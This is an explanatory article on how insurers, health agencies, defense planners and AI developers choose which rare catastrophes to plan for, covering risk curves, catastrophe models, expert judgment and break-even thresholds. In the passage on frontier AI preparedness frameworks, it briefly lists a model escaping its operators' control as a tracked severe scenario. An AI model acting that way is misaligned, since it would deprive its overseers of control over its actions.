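# How Organizations Decide Which Unlikely Scenarios Are Worth Planning For

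## What it means to plan for an unlikely event

Insurers, public health agencies, defense ministries and companies that develop artificial intelligence can all describe far more disasters than they have the money and staff to plan for, so they have to choose which ones to prepare for. Most of these disasters are unlikely in any given year. A scenario is a described chain of events that leads to a harm and is specific enough to plan against. Scenario triage sorts scenarios into those that get planning resources now, those that somebody only watches, and those that the organization sets aside.

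Ignoring every unlikely event has failed before. Hodge (2021), in *How to Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, quotes a consultant, Jim DeLoach, who said that banks in 2008 believed the mortgage market would survive because it had gone 125 years without incident. The British government did plan for a pandemic, but the pandemic it planned for was influenza. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, compared the official planning scenarios of 2019, which assumed 820,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and 200 from any other new infectious disease. Covid-19 fell into the second category, and by June 2023 official figures put UK deaths involving it at more than 225,000. Hallett concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", and that two earlier coronavirus outbreaks, SARS and MERS, had made another one at pandemic scale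 foreseeable.

Unlikely events also add up. An organization that faces 100 unrelated dangers, each with a 0.5% chance of happening this year, has about a 39% chance of experiencing at least one of them.

Organizations cannot plan for the whole list, though. Katharine Hammond directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which coordinated the UK's national risk assessments. She told the inquiry that planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken more capacity than the office realistically had. Businesses have the same problem. "No business can treat every risk facing them," said Camilla Winlo, a data-risk consultant whom Hodge interviewed.

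### The steps of scenario triage

Nearly all organizations take some version of the same six steps. They list scenarios, judge how likely and how severe each one is, select some to plan for, decide how much to spend on them, rehearse, and review the list.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the first two steps a form that analysts still use. They asked what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario then becomes a row in a table, with a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. They define the risk as the whole table. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023) uses the same three questions and adds a fourth, about the period within which the event might happen.

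No such table is ever complete. This was the main complaint from critics of an early study of nuclear reactor safety, who worried about scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed adding a line called "other", with its own probability. They noted that one piece of evidence about that probability is always available, which is that no "other" scenario has happened yet. If one had, it would be on the list. They also argued that an incomplete list is not by itself a reason against building reactors, because the list of dangers for any alternative is incomplete too.

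Each line also represents a range of events. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, and in the British assessments "influenza pandemic" covered pandemics of every kind. The choice of example therefore matters. The Department of Health and Social Care based its scenario for other new diseases on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, which killed 774 people worldwide. Hallett called this a significant error, because it led planners to expect a disease that would not spread widely enough to cause a pandemic.

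According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), British officials draw up the national list of risks by consulting experts inside and outside government, and a department or other public body then takes responsibility for each risk and assesses it. Under the 2019 method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials could leave out a risk before scoring it if its description was too specific or they had too little evidence to assess it. Such a rule keeps the remaining scores comparable, but it also tends to exclude new dangers, which have no track record.

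Scoring usually means placing each scenario on two scales. Health officials who follow the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) write the scenario first, then score from 1 to 5 its likelihood over the next five years and its impact on health, health care, the economy and society. The UK government applies similar scales to 95 national risks in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Its likelihood bands range from below 0.2% to above 25%, measured over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen gets the top score for impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. Spread evenly over the five years, that is a yearly chance of between about 1% and 5.6%, so a pandemic that is unlikely in any one year is much more likely to happen at some point in a working lifetime.

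Organizations tend to drop rare events when they choose which risks to plan for. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found that the government's process had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks", according to CSER, a Cambridge research center that studies extreme risks. DeLoach told Hodge that company boards, too, will not listen to plans for remote, niche scenarios such as an asteroid strike, and recommended asking how a major disruption of any origin would hurt the business. Winlo added that a firm can notice it depends too heavily on one sales channel without imagining a pandemic.

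The UK government similarly prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, and keeps stockpiles and expert response teams that are useful whatever the cause. This reduces the number of scenarios to plan for, but planners must still decide how many things to assume will go wrong together. *Are we ready?*, a House of Lords committee report, argues that British plans still deal with power cuts, cyberattacks and water shortages one at a time, rather than with several emergencies that set each other off.

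Once an organization has selected its scenarios, it has to decide how much to spend on precautions, and no calculation settles the amount. The National Academies committee wrote that risk analyses inform decisions but do not dictate them, and Hallett left the division of public money to elected politicians. An organization can select a scenario and still not pay for enough precautions. In 2018–2019 Northern Ireland's Department of Health recorded in its own risk register that the health and social care sector might be unable to cope with an emergency because of inadequate planning. Hallett found that too little was done in response, and the inquiry was told that this was due to a lack of resources.

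Rehearsal shows whether the plan works, and defense planners have the widest range of techniques for it. In a war game, players make decisions under set rules and live with the results. In a red team, a group takes the adversary's side and looks for weaknesses. The National Academies committee noted that realistic exercises with forces in the field are so expensive that planners can run only a few, whereas they can run tabletop games and computer simulations for many scenarios. None of these techniques gives a probability. A war game follows only the path its players choose, and other players might have chosen another.

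The last step in planning is review, which organizations easily neglect. Northern Ireland did not update its risk assessment between 2013 and January 2020. Hallett recommended that the UK hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published findings within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. In revising the national register for 2026, the UK government added a "digital resilience failure" after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. It also raised its impact score for a loss of drinking water to the maximum, because further analysis indicated much greater effects on essential services than it had expected.

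### Chance and loss in small numbers

A probability can describe how often something happens, such as a flood in one year out of ten. If an event has happened only once or never, there is no such track record, so its probability expresses a degree of confidence instead. Kaplan and Garrick made this concrete with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Calling an event 0.1% likely means being as confident that it will happen as that a blindfolded person will draw one particular coupon from the well-mixed basket.

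Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose that one danger has a 10% chance each year of costing an organization £10 million, and another has a 0.1% chance of costing it £1 billion. The expected loss is the same in both cases:

- 10% × £10 million = £1 million a year
- 0.1% × £1 billion = £1 million a year

Over a very long time, the two losses would cost about the same. But an organization with £50 million in reserve would survive the smaller loss and not the larger one. Even if it never topped up the reserve, it would run out of money only after six of the smaller losses. If at most one can happen each year, the chance of six within ten years is about 1 in 6,800, while the chance of the single large loss in that time is about 1 in 100.

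This is why Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability *times* consequence. They preferred probability *and* consequence, since multiplying the two makes a rare catastrophe look identical to a frequent nuisance. Their alternative was to arrange the scenarios by severity and ask, for each level of damage, how likely a loss at least that large is. Adding a third danger between the other two, and assuming that at most one of the three happens in a year, gives this table:

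| Loss | Chance per year | Return period | Expected loss per year | Chance of a loss this large or larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 10% | 10 years | £1 million | 11.1% |
| £100 million | 1% | 100 years | £1 million | 1.1% |
| £1 billion | 0.1% | 1,000 years | £1 million | 0.1% |

On a graph, the last column falls in steps from left to right, and Kaplan and Garrick called the smoothed version a risk curve. The far end of the curve is the tail, the part of a probability distribution that holds the rare, extreme outcomes. In this example, the £50 million reserve is enough in 98.9% of years. The other 1.1% account for £2 million of the £3 million expected loss, and an organization that judged its position by ordinary years would miss almost all of that £2 million.

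The return period in the third column is another way to state a yearly probability. A 1-in-200-year event has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. The phrase misleads people into thinking that after one such event, another won't happen for 200 years. In *100 year flood*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) defines a 100-year flood as one with a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so about 10,000 would be expected in a million years, and two can occur close together.

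If an event has a yearly probability *p*, the chance of at least one occurrence in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every year passes without one. For a 1-in-200-year event, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. Over 200 years it is only 63%. The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption is safe where technology or politics changes quickly.

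### Methods, and what they protect

Planners use three main kinds of method to choose which unlikely events to plan for. An expected-value threshold compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would avert. If £1 million spent this year would entirely prevent a £1 billion loss, the spending pays for itself once the chance of that loss this year exceeds the break-even probability of 0.1%. In a stress test, planners assume that a severe scenario has happened and ask what the organization would lose or fail to do. They need a reason to choose that scenario over others, but not its exact probability. A precautionary rule calls for action against a grave possible harm without requiring a probability estimate.

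Organizations often combine these methods with a probability cutoff, below which they don't plan for a risk. Hallett recorded that for Britain's 2019 assessment, officials left out any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening within a year or two.

The method that suits an organization depends partly on what it is trying to protect. An insurer protects its solvency, its ability to pay claims after a terrible year. Its losses and reserves are both measured in money, so European rules tie the capital it must hold to a 1-in-200-year loss. A public health agency protects lives. Its scenarios are measured in deaths and cases, and no reserve can reverse a death, so it matters whether the agency plans to prevent the harm or only to cope with it. Hallett found that British planners had treated the illness and deaths in their influenza scenario as inevitable and had prepared to deal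 with the impact. A defense ministry protects its ability to respond. Its opponents choose when to act and can look for gaps in the ministry's preparations, which is one reason defense planners put so much work into imagining what those opponents might do.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have come to the problem more recently. They are a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The severe scenarios that concern them include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out damaging cyberattacks, or escaping its operators' control. A preparedness framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it has chosen to track and what it does when a model could cause them. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and the 2025 version tracked a risk only if it met set criteria,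 including plausibility and severity. Such policies typically set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which the developer must have safeguards in place, and the developer tests its models to see whether they have reached them. The UK government treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow and continuing one, and also monitors how AI worsens sudden events such as cyberattacks.

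## How the chance of a rare event is estimated

An expected-value threshold or a probability cutoff only works if someone can estimate how likely the event is. Insurers can use long records of storms and claims. Pandemic planners have a few hundred past epidemics to study. Planners for nuclear terrorism have almost no cases, so they depend on expert judgment.

### Simulated catastrophes

Car insurers can estimate the chance of a crash by counting past crashes, but property insurers have too little data to do the same for a hurricane that comes once in a century. Records cover few such storms, and many of the houses now at risk were built after the last one. After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, the industry turned to catastrophe models, which are computer simulations that estimate the losses missing from the records.

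Modelers first generate many thousands of artificial storms whose tracks, strengths and frequencies follow the historical record and the physics of hurricanes. For each storm, they compute the wind speed at every insured address. A damage function then uses the wind speed and the building's construction to estimate the share of the building's value that would be lost. If that share is 20% for a $300,000 house, the damage is $60,000, and the insurer pays $54,000 after a $6,000 deductible. The insurer's loss from that storm is the sum of these payments over all insured houses.

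Next, the modelers arrange the storms into simulated years. Suppose they simulate 10,000 years and rank them by the insurer's total loss. Losses equal or exceed the 50th-largest figure in 50 of the 10,000 years, or 0.5% of them, so that figure is the insurer's 1-in-200-year loss. Doing this for every rank produces an exceedance curve, the insurer's version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. The average loss over all 10,000 years is the expected loss per year.

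The model simulates 10,000 years of storms, but the Atlantic hurricane record begins in 1851, so everything the model produces about storms rarer than those in the record is extrapolation. A longer simulation reduces random noise in the curve, but it cannot correct a wrong damage function or add a kind of damage that the modelers left out. Much of the loss from Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, came from flooding after levees failed in New Orleans, and hurricane models of the time largely omitted such flooding.

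### Extrapolating from past epidemics

Another approach is to fit a curve directly to past events and extend it to sizes that have rarely or never occurred. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) did this in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, using 395 epidemics that occurred between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics, and they wanted outbreaks that had run their natural course. They had death tolls for 182, knew that another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and had only dates for the other 105.

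One study measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. The influenza of 1918–1920 killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. The intensities fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve that statisticians often use for extremes. In its tail, the chance of exceeding an intensity *i* is proportional to *i*^(−0.71), so a tenfold increase in intensity cuts that chance only about fivefold. Under a bell curve, epidemics far larger than usual would practically never happen.

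The fitted curve gives any single epidemic about a 0.35% chance of being at least as intense as the 1918 influenza. The yearly chance of such an epidemic therefore depends on how often epidemics start. It is about 1% with three a year and about 0.25% with seven a decade. Marani and colleagues let the rate of new epidemics vary over time and found that the yearly chance ranged from about 0.3% to 1.9% over four centuries. It was 1.1% around 1918, and the number of epidemics in 2000–2019 implies 0.25%, a return period of 400 years.

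The estimate depends heavily on the method. A conventional calculation with a constant rate gives a return period of 235 years instead of 400, which makes the yearly chance about 70% higher. The study's 95% confidence interval, 332 to 489 years, allows for errors of up to 50% in the historical intensities, but not for the possibility that a curve drawn from epidemics before 1945 is wrong for a world with modern medicine and mass air travel. The interval also doesn't cover future change. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the return period would fall to 127 years.

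The study also gives a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like Covid-19 in one's lifetime. This assumes a 100-year lifetime and a pandemic eight times as deadly as Covid-19, which is roughly what modeling suggested for some countries if they had taken no measures. At the intensity Covid-19 had reached by 2021, the return period is 59 years, and the same calculation gives a lifetime chance of about 82%.

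### Scores and expert judgment

To choose which animal viruses to make vaccines against, health officials need risk estimates for individual viruses, which a curve for epidemics in general doesn't provide. For influenza, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asks experts to score individual viruses using its *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool*. The tool covers emergence, which is the risk that a virus becomes able to spread steadily between people, and the impact on public health if it does. Experts score the virus from 1 to 10 on ten elements. Analysts average the scores for each element, multiply the averages by weights and add up the results. A total below 4 counts as low risk, and a total of 8 or more as high.

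CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2024) gives the results for an H5N1 bird flu virus from a patient in Texas, whose case was part of an outbreak linked to dairy cattle:

| Element | Average score | Weight for emergence | Weight for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections | 4.75 | 29.3% | 14.3% |
| Transmission in laboratory animals | 7.00 | 19.3% | 3.4% |
| Binding to human cell receptors | 3.00 | 14.3% | 6.5% |
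| Lack of immunity in the population | 9.14 | 11.0% | 19.3% |
| Infections in animals | 7.00 | 8.5% | 1.0% |
| Genetic signs of adaptation | 6.50 | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Mismatch with existing vaccines | 4.71 | 4.8% | 8.5% |
| Global spread in animals | 6.17 | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Severity of disease | 6.71 | 2.1% | 29.3% |
| Lack of antiviral treatments | 3.40 | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| **Weighted total** | | **5.79** | **6.12** |

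Both totals are in the moderate range. The emergence score was 0.66 higher than that of the H5N1 virus CDC had assessed the year before. In one experiment, the Texas virus had spread through the air to four of six ferrets, while earlier viruses of its type had not spread significantly this way. In May 2025 CDC scored two newer H5N1 viruses slightly lower, at 5.59 and 5.21 for emergence and 5.91 and 6.0 for impact, according to CIDRAP's *CDC review of two more US H5N1 viruses similar to earlier assessments*.

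An emergence score of 5.79 can't be read as a 5.79% or 57.9% chance, because it doesn't refer to any period of time and a virus with the lowest possible marks on every element would still score 1. The weights match a formula that uses only the order in which experts ranked the ten elements, and don't come from the history of pandemics. The first element gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ÷ 10, or 29.3%, the second gets the same sum without the 1, also divided by 10, and so on.

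Adding the elements together also hides how they depend on one another. A virus that attaches poorly to human cells is unlikely to spread between people, whatever its other properties, so a probability calculation would give it a low result. In the CDC tool, however, cutting the binding score from 3 to 1 lowers the emergence total by only 0.29. Missing data can change the total more. When H7N9 bird flu appeared in China in 2013, CDC had no results on transmission in animals, so analysts tried scores of 1, 7 and 10 for that element and got emergence totals of 5.2, 6.4 and 7.0.

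The tool ranks viruses to help officials decide which vaccines to develop and what to study next. CDC states that the tool cannot predict the next pandemic. A virus with a moderate score can still pose little present danger. CDC called the immediate risk to the public low in 2024, and *Avian Influenza A(H5)*, an assessment by the Center for Outbreak Response Innovation at Johns Hopkins, still rated the current risk low in May 2026.

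Experts can give probabilities instead of scores, but they tend to be overconfident. The National Academies committee described an experiment in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. The true value fell outside the ranges 41% of the time, and 23% of the time after a round of feedback. People also tend to find a scenario more believable as it gains detail, although each added detail can only make it less probable. In another study, when people separately estimated the shares of deaths due to accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes, the total was about 70% higher than when people judged unnatural deaths as a single category. A planning team that splits one danger into many scenarios could overestimate the total probability in the same way.

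One remedy is to test the experts. In a method Roger Cooke published in 1991, experts also answer "seed questions" whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Experts who do well on these get more weight, and often some experts get none. In most studies, the weighted forecasts were better calibrated than a simple average, meaning that events given a 10% chance happened closer to 10% of the time.

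Forecasting tournaments do something similar with much larger groups. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting contest run by a US intelligence research agency, found that some people without formal expertise were unusually good at predicting world events. According to the National Academies committee, these "superforecasters" often outperform intelligence experts with access to classified information.

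Skilled near-term forecasters have not settled disagreements about how likely catastrophes are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters together with experts on AI, biological, nuclear and other risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

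In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on such questions and their views on long-run risk, so the check did not show which group was more likely to be right about extinction.

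### Adversaries who adapt

Terrorists, unlike hurricanes, may seek out the least protected target. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment used an event tree, a diagram that splits an attack into steps such as choosing a pathogen, a target and a method of release. Experts supplied a probability for each branch. In 2008, a National Research Council committee objected that this treated terrorists' choices as random events, even though terrorists can observe defenses and plan around them. The committee recommended modeling terrorists as intelligent adversaries and advised against relying on the assessment until the department had corrected its faults.

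Treating the probabilities of attack as fixed can overstate the benefit of a defense, because attackers may respond by changing weapons. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an attack each year, and the attackers are equally likely to use pathogen A, which would kill 10,000 people, or pathogen B, which would kill 8,000. The expected loss is 180 deaths a year. A new vaccine then cuts the deaths from A to 1,000. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected loss falls by half, to 90. If the attackers respond by always choosing B, it falls only to 160. Fixed probabilities can also understate the benefit, since good defenses may persuade attackers to give up altogether.

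Analysts also have very little evidence for estimating the chance of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. The National Academies committee noted that the only direct evidence from war is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A large terrorism database listed 13 events involving radiological weapons, but ten of them came from one person who mailed radioactive minerals to Japanese government offices over three days. Analysts can also use near misses and false alarms, though governments may since have fixed the faults that caused them. To fill the gaps, analysts often assume that an adversary will act consistently. The committee thought this assumption more reasonable for states and organized groups than for lone attackers, and it warned that even stable adversaries change their strategies.

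The committee still favored risk analysis. In a 2024 follow-up report, the National Academies recommended breaking a scenario into steps and estimating the probability of each step given the ones before it. Recent risk models for AI misuse take the same approach. Suppose a terrorist group has a 10% chance of seeking nuclear material, a 5% chance of getting it if it tries, a 20% chance of then building a weapon, and a 50% chance of then delivering it. The chance that all four happen is 0.05%. If each figure should be twice as high, the true probability is 16 times as high, so the total deserves little confidence. But breaking the scenario into steps lets people see exactly where they disagree and which step a defense would make harder.

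Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem either. The space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, flew despite warnings from engineers who had no large statistical trials to support them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses this case to argue that decision-makers have to work with rough, contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. An official who won't put a number on nuclear terrorism still has to set a budget for port security, and any budget implies some view of how likely an attack is.

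### When the estimate itself is wrong

All these methods can produce a tiny probability through a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

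The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that analysts calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, that their argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first part of the formula comes to about one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about 1,000 times the analysts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed.

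A 1-in-1,000 chance that a paper has a serious flaw is probably too low an estimate. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but based on one statistical model, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Ord and colleagues distinguished errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory of how the Earth cooled put its age at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. As for calculation, studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when they give drugs, even though lives depend on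 it.

The paper's main example is particle colliders. Some people feared that the collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%, far more than the risk they had calculated. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found a gap. The argument had used the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a universe in which their own planet had survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a risk estimate does not always mean the danger was greater.

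The second part of the formula is hard to estimate because, as Ord and colleagues acknowledged, we have very little idea how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails. Changing that figure in the first example from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million lowers the total from about one in a million to two in a billion. The formula is therefore better at exposing false precision than at producing a new estimate. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who analyzed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

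Unknown errors could also make the true risk lower, but when an estimate is already close to zero, there is far more room above it than below. For more ordinary risks, the correction is modest. An insurer might estimate the chance of a certain loss at 0.5% a year, using a model that has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. If the chance of the loss is 2% when the model is wrong, the overall chance is 0.65%, and a 1-in-200-year loss becomes roughly a 1-in-154-year one.

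Adding a second, independent argument helps more than refining the first. If two safety arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Mangano and a colleague took this approach with black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would vanish almost at once. They also argued that if stable black holes could consume the Earth quickly, ones created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Arguments that share data or assumptions give less protection, because one mistake can invalidate them all.

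## Expected-value thresholds: how likely an event must be to justify the cost

Even planners who distrust every estimate of a rare event's probability can often decide whether to pay for a precaution, because they may only need to know whether the true value is above or below the break-even probability.

If an event has a yearly probability *p*, and a precaution would avoid a loss of *L*, the expected benefit is *p* × *L* a year. The precaution is worth its yearly cost, *C*, if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Dividing both sides by *L* gives:

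break-even probability = *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose a health ministry could keep a stockpile of drugs for £20 million a year. A pandemic would cost the country £5 billion, and the drugs would cut that loss by 40%, or £2 billion. The break-even probability is £20 million ÷ £2 billion, so the stockpile pays for itself if the yearly chance of a pandemic exceeds 1%.

Experts who put the chance at 2% and 10% differ by a factor of five, but both would support the stockpile because their estimates are above the 1% threshold. When estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, a minister who finds them equally believable should use their average. For estimates of 0.5% and 3%, that is 1.75%, which is above the threshold. More research on the probability is worth paying for only if it could change the decision.

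The other numbers in the formula can be just as uncertain. If the drugs turned out to cut the loss by 10% instead of 40%, the threshold would rise to 4%. If the same drugs would also help in a second kind of emergency, the planner should add that benefit to the first, because a threshold calculated for one scenario is too high for a precaution that is useful in several.

### Smallpox vaccination

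Vaccination had wiped out smallpox by 1980, but after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might use the virus as a weapon. They had to decide whether to start vaccinating again before any attack. The vaccine contains a live virus that occasionally kills the person who receives it or someone that person infects, so resuming vaccination would itself cause some deaths.

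Bozzette, Boer and colleagues (2003), in *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, simulated five scenarios. They based the spread of the disease on outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War, and assumed that officials would respond by isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts. The expected deaths, from smallpox or the vaccine, were:

| Scenario | Expected deaths |
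|---|---|
| Release from a laboratory | 7 |
| Infected people deliberately spreading the virus | 19 |
| Attack on a building | 300 |
| Low-impact attack on an airport | 2,735 |
| High-impact attack on an airport | 54,729 |

Vaccinating the public in the affected region after an attack would add little to this response. Vaccinating health workers in advance would save lives in the larger attacks but would kill an estimated 25 people. On average, it would save more lives than it took if the chance of a building attack exceeded 22%, or that of a high-impact airport attack exceeded 0.2%. Dividing 25 deaths by each threshold gives the number of lives that vaccination would save if the attack happened, which is about 114 for the building and 12,500 for the airport. The vaccine deaths happen once but the protection lasts for years, so the thresholds apply to the chance of an attack over that whole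 period.

Vaccinating the public as well would raise the expected vaccine deaths from 25 to 482. With health workers already protected, a building attack would still cause about 186 deaths. That is fewer than the 457 additional vaccine deaths, so vaccinating the public would not be justified even if the attack were certain. A high-impact airport attack would still cause about 42,000 deaths. Even if vaccinating the public prevented all of them, the probability of an attack would have to be at least 1.1% to justify the additional vaccine deaths, more than five times the threshold for vaccinating health workers.

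Bozzette and colleagues favored vaccinating health workers against smallpox in advance unless the chance of any attack was very low, but favored vaccinating the public only if a national attack or multiple attacks were likely. The threshold was lower for health workers because there are few of them and smallpox patients go to them for help. The United States had about 10 million health workers, or 3% to 4% of the population. According to Relias Media's *RAND study*, they made up 57% of the people infected in the laboratory scenario and 19% in the airport attacks.

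Martin Meltzer of the CDC looked at the same choice from one person's point of view. Meltzer (2003), in *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, compared a person's risk of catching smallpox before officials detected an attack with the risk of serious harm from the vaccine. The vaccine was 98% effective and seriously harmed 1 person in 100,000. The person should accept it if:

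chance of attack × chance of catching smallpox in an attack × 0.98 > 1/100,000

For an attack that caused 1,000 cases before detection, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Person | Chance of catching smallpox in an attack | Break-even chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Any US resident | 1 in 280,000 | None |
| Resident of a city of 9 million that is the only target | 1 in 9,000 | About 1 in 11 |
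| Health worker at high risk of contact | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Member of a smallpox investigation team | 1 in 6 | About 1 in 16,000 |

Even a certain attack would not justify vaccinating an ordinary resident, or a health worker whose chance of infection is 1 in 100,000. Most health workers would be far from the outbreak. Meltzer noted that many of those the government asked to volunteer for vaccination in 2003 questioned the need for it.

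Health care workers could reasonably refuse a vaccine that Bozzette and colleagues thought the country should give them. A national count includes every life that vaccination saves, including those of people an infected nurse would otherwise infect. Bozzette told Relias Media that most individual workers would probably not benefit, but vaccination was right for public health and national security.

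The two models also measured different harms. Bozzette and colleagues counted deaths, whereas Meltzer's main calculation treated a case of smallpox and a serious vaccine reaction as equally bad. Smallpox is much deadlier, so Meltzer also tried counting one case as equal to 35 reactions, which lowered the ordinary resident's threshold to about 8%. However, heart inflammation in the 2003 program was about ten times as common as the reactions in the main calculation, so including it would raise the thresholds tenfold.

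### Counterterrorism spending

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used break-even analysis to judge a much larger precaution. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, estimated that the United States spent $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before September 11, 2001. They then asked how many attacks a year would have to be on the way, if nobody did anything to stop them, for the extra money to pay for itself:

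attacks per year = cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

Mueller and Stewart assumed that the extra spending of $75 billion a year removed 50% of the risk, and that older security measures and a more watchful public removed another 45%. An attack like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing costs about $500 million, including the business lost while police searched for the bombers. The threshold is therefore $75 billion ÷ ($500 million × 50%), or 300 such attacks a year. The table also shows the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget, which they generously assumed to remove 90% of the risk by itself.

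| Attack | Loss | Needed to justify $75 billion a year | Needed to justify the FBI's $3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year | 7 a year |
| London transport, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 2 every 3 years |
| September 11, 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 60 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 300 years |
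| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 1,500 years |

In the 12 years after 2001, 54 cases of planned or actual Islamist violence in the United States came to light, and the attackers killed 19 people. Mueller and Stewart thought it implausible that many of the foiled plots would have caused $500 million in damage, and concluded that the increase in spending was not justified. They were less sure about the FBI's spending, because some readers might find one attack like September 11 every 60 years plausible.

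Organizations can use the same method to decide which precautions in a budget are worth their cost. Mueller and Stewart judged hardened cockpit doors worth the money. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work and appeared to reduce the risk very little. The cheapest measures often reduce risk the most. In one study of shopping centers, getting people to report suspicious packages cut the risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrances cut it by 15%.

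Some critics replied that the average year is a poor guide to terrorism. *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism* (Anderson, 2017) defends this view against the popular comparison of terrorism deaths with bathtub deaths. Bathtub deaths come from many small, unrelated accidents, so their number barely changes from year to year, whereas one terrorist attack can kill thousands.

In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) fitted curves to 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, leaving out September 11. They estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack as large as September 11 over those 40 years. In one of their curves, about 1 in 3,000 attacks that kill ten or more people is that large, but attacks of that size account for roughly a tenth of the expected deaths.

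This is a good reason to distrust the bathtub comparison, but it is a weaker objection to the break-even table, which includes very large attacks. Spread evenly over the 40 years, Clauset and Woodard's estimate is 0.3% to 1.1% a year for the whole world. The break-even rate for the $75 billion was 75% a year in the United States alone. For the FBI it was 1.7%, close enough to the estimate that smaller attacks could make up the difference. The historical rate also understates the danger without counterterrorism, because it includes only attacks that happened despite the defenses of the time.

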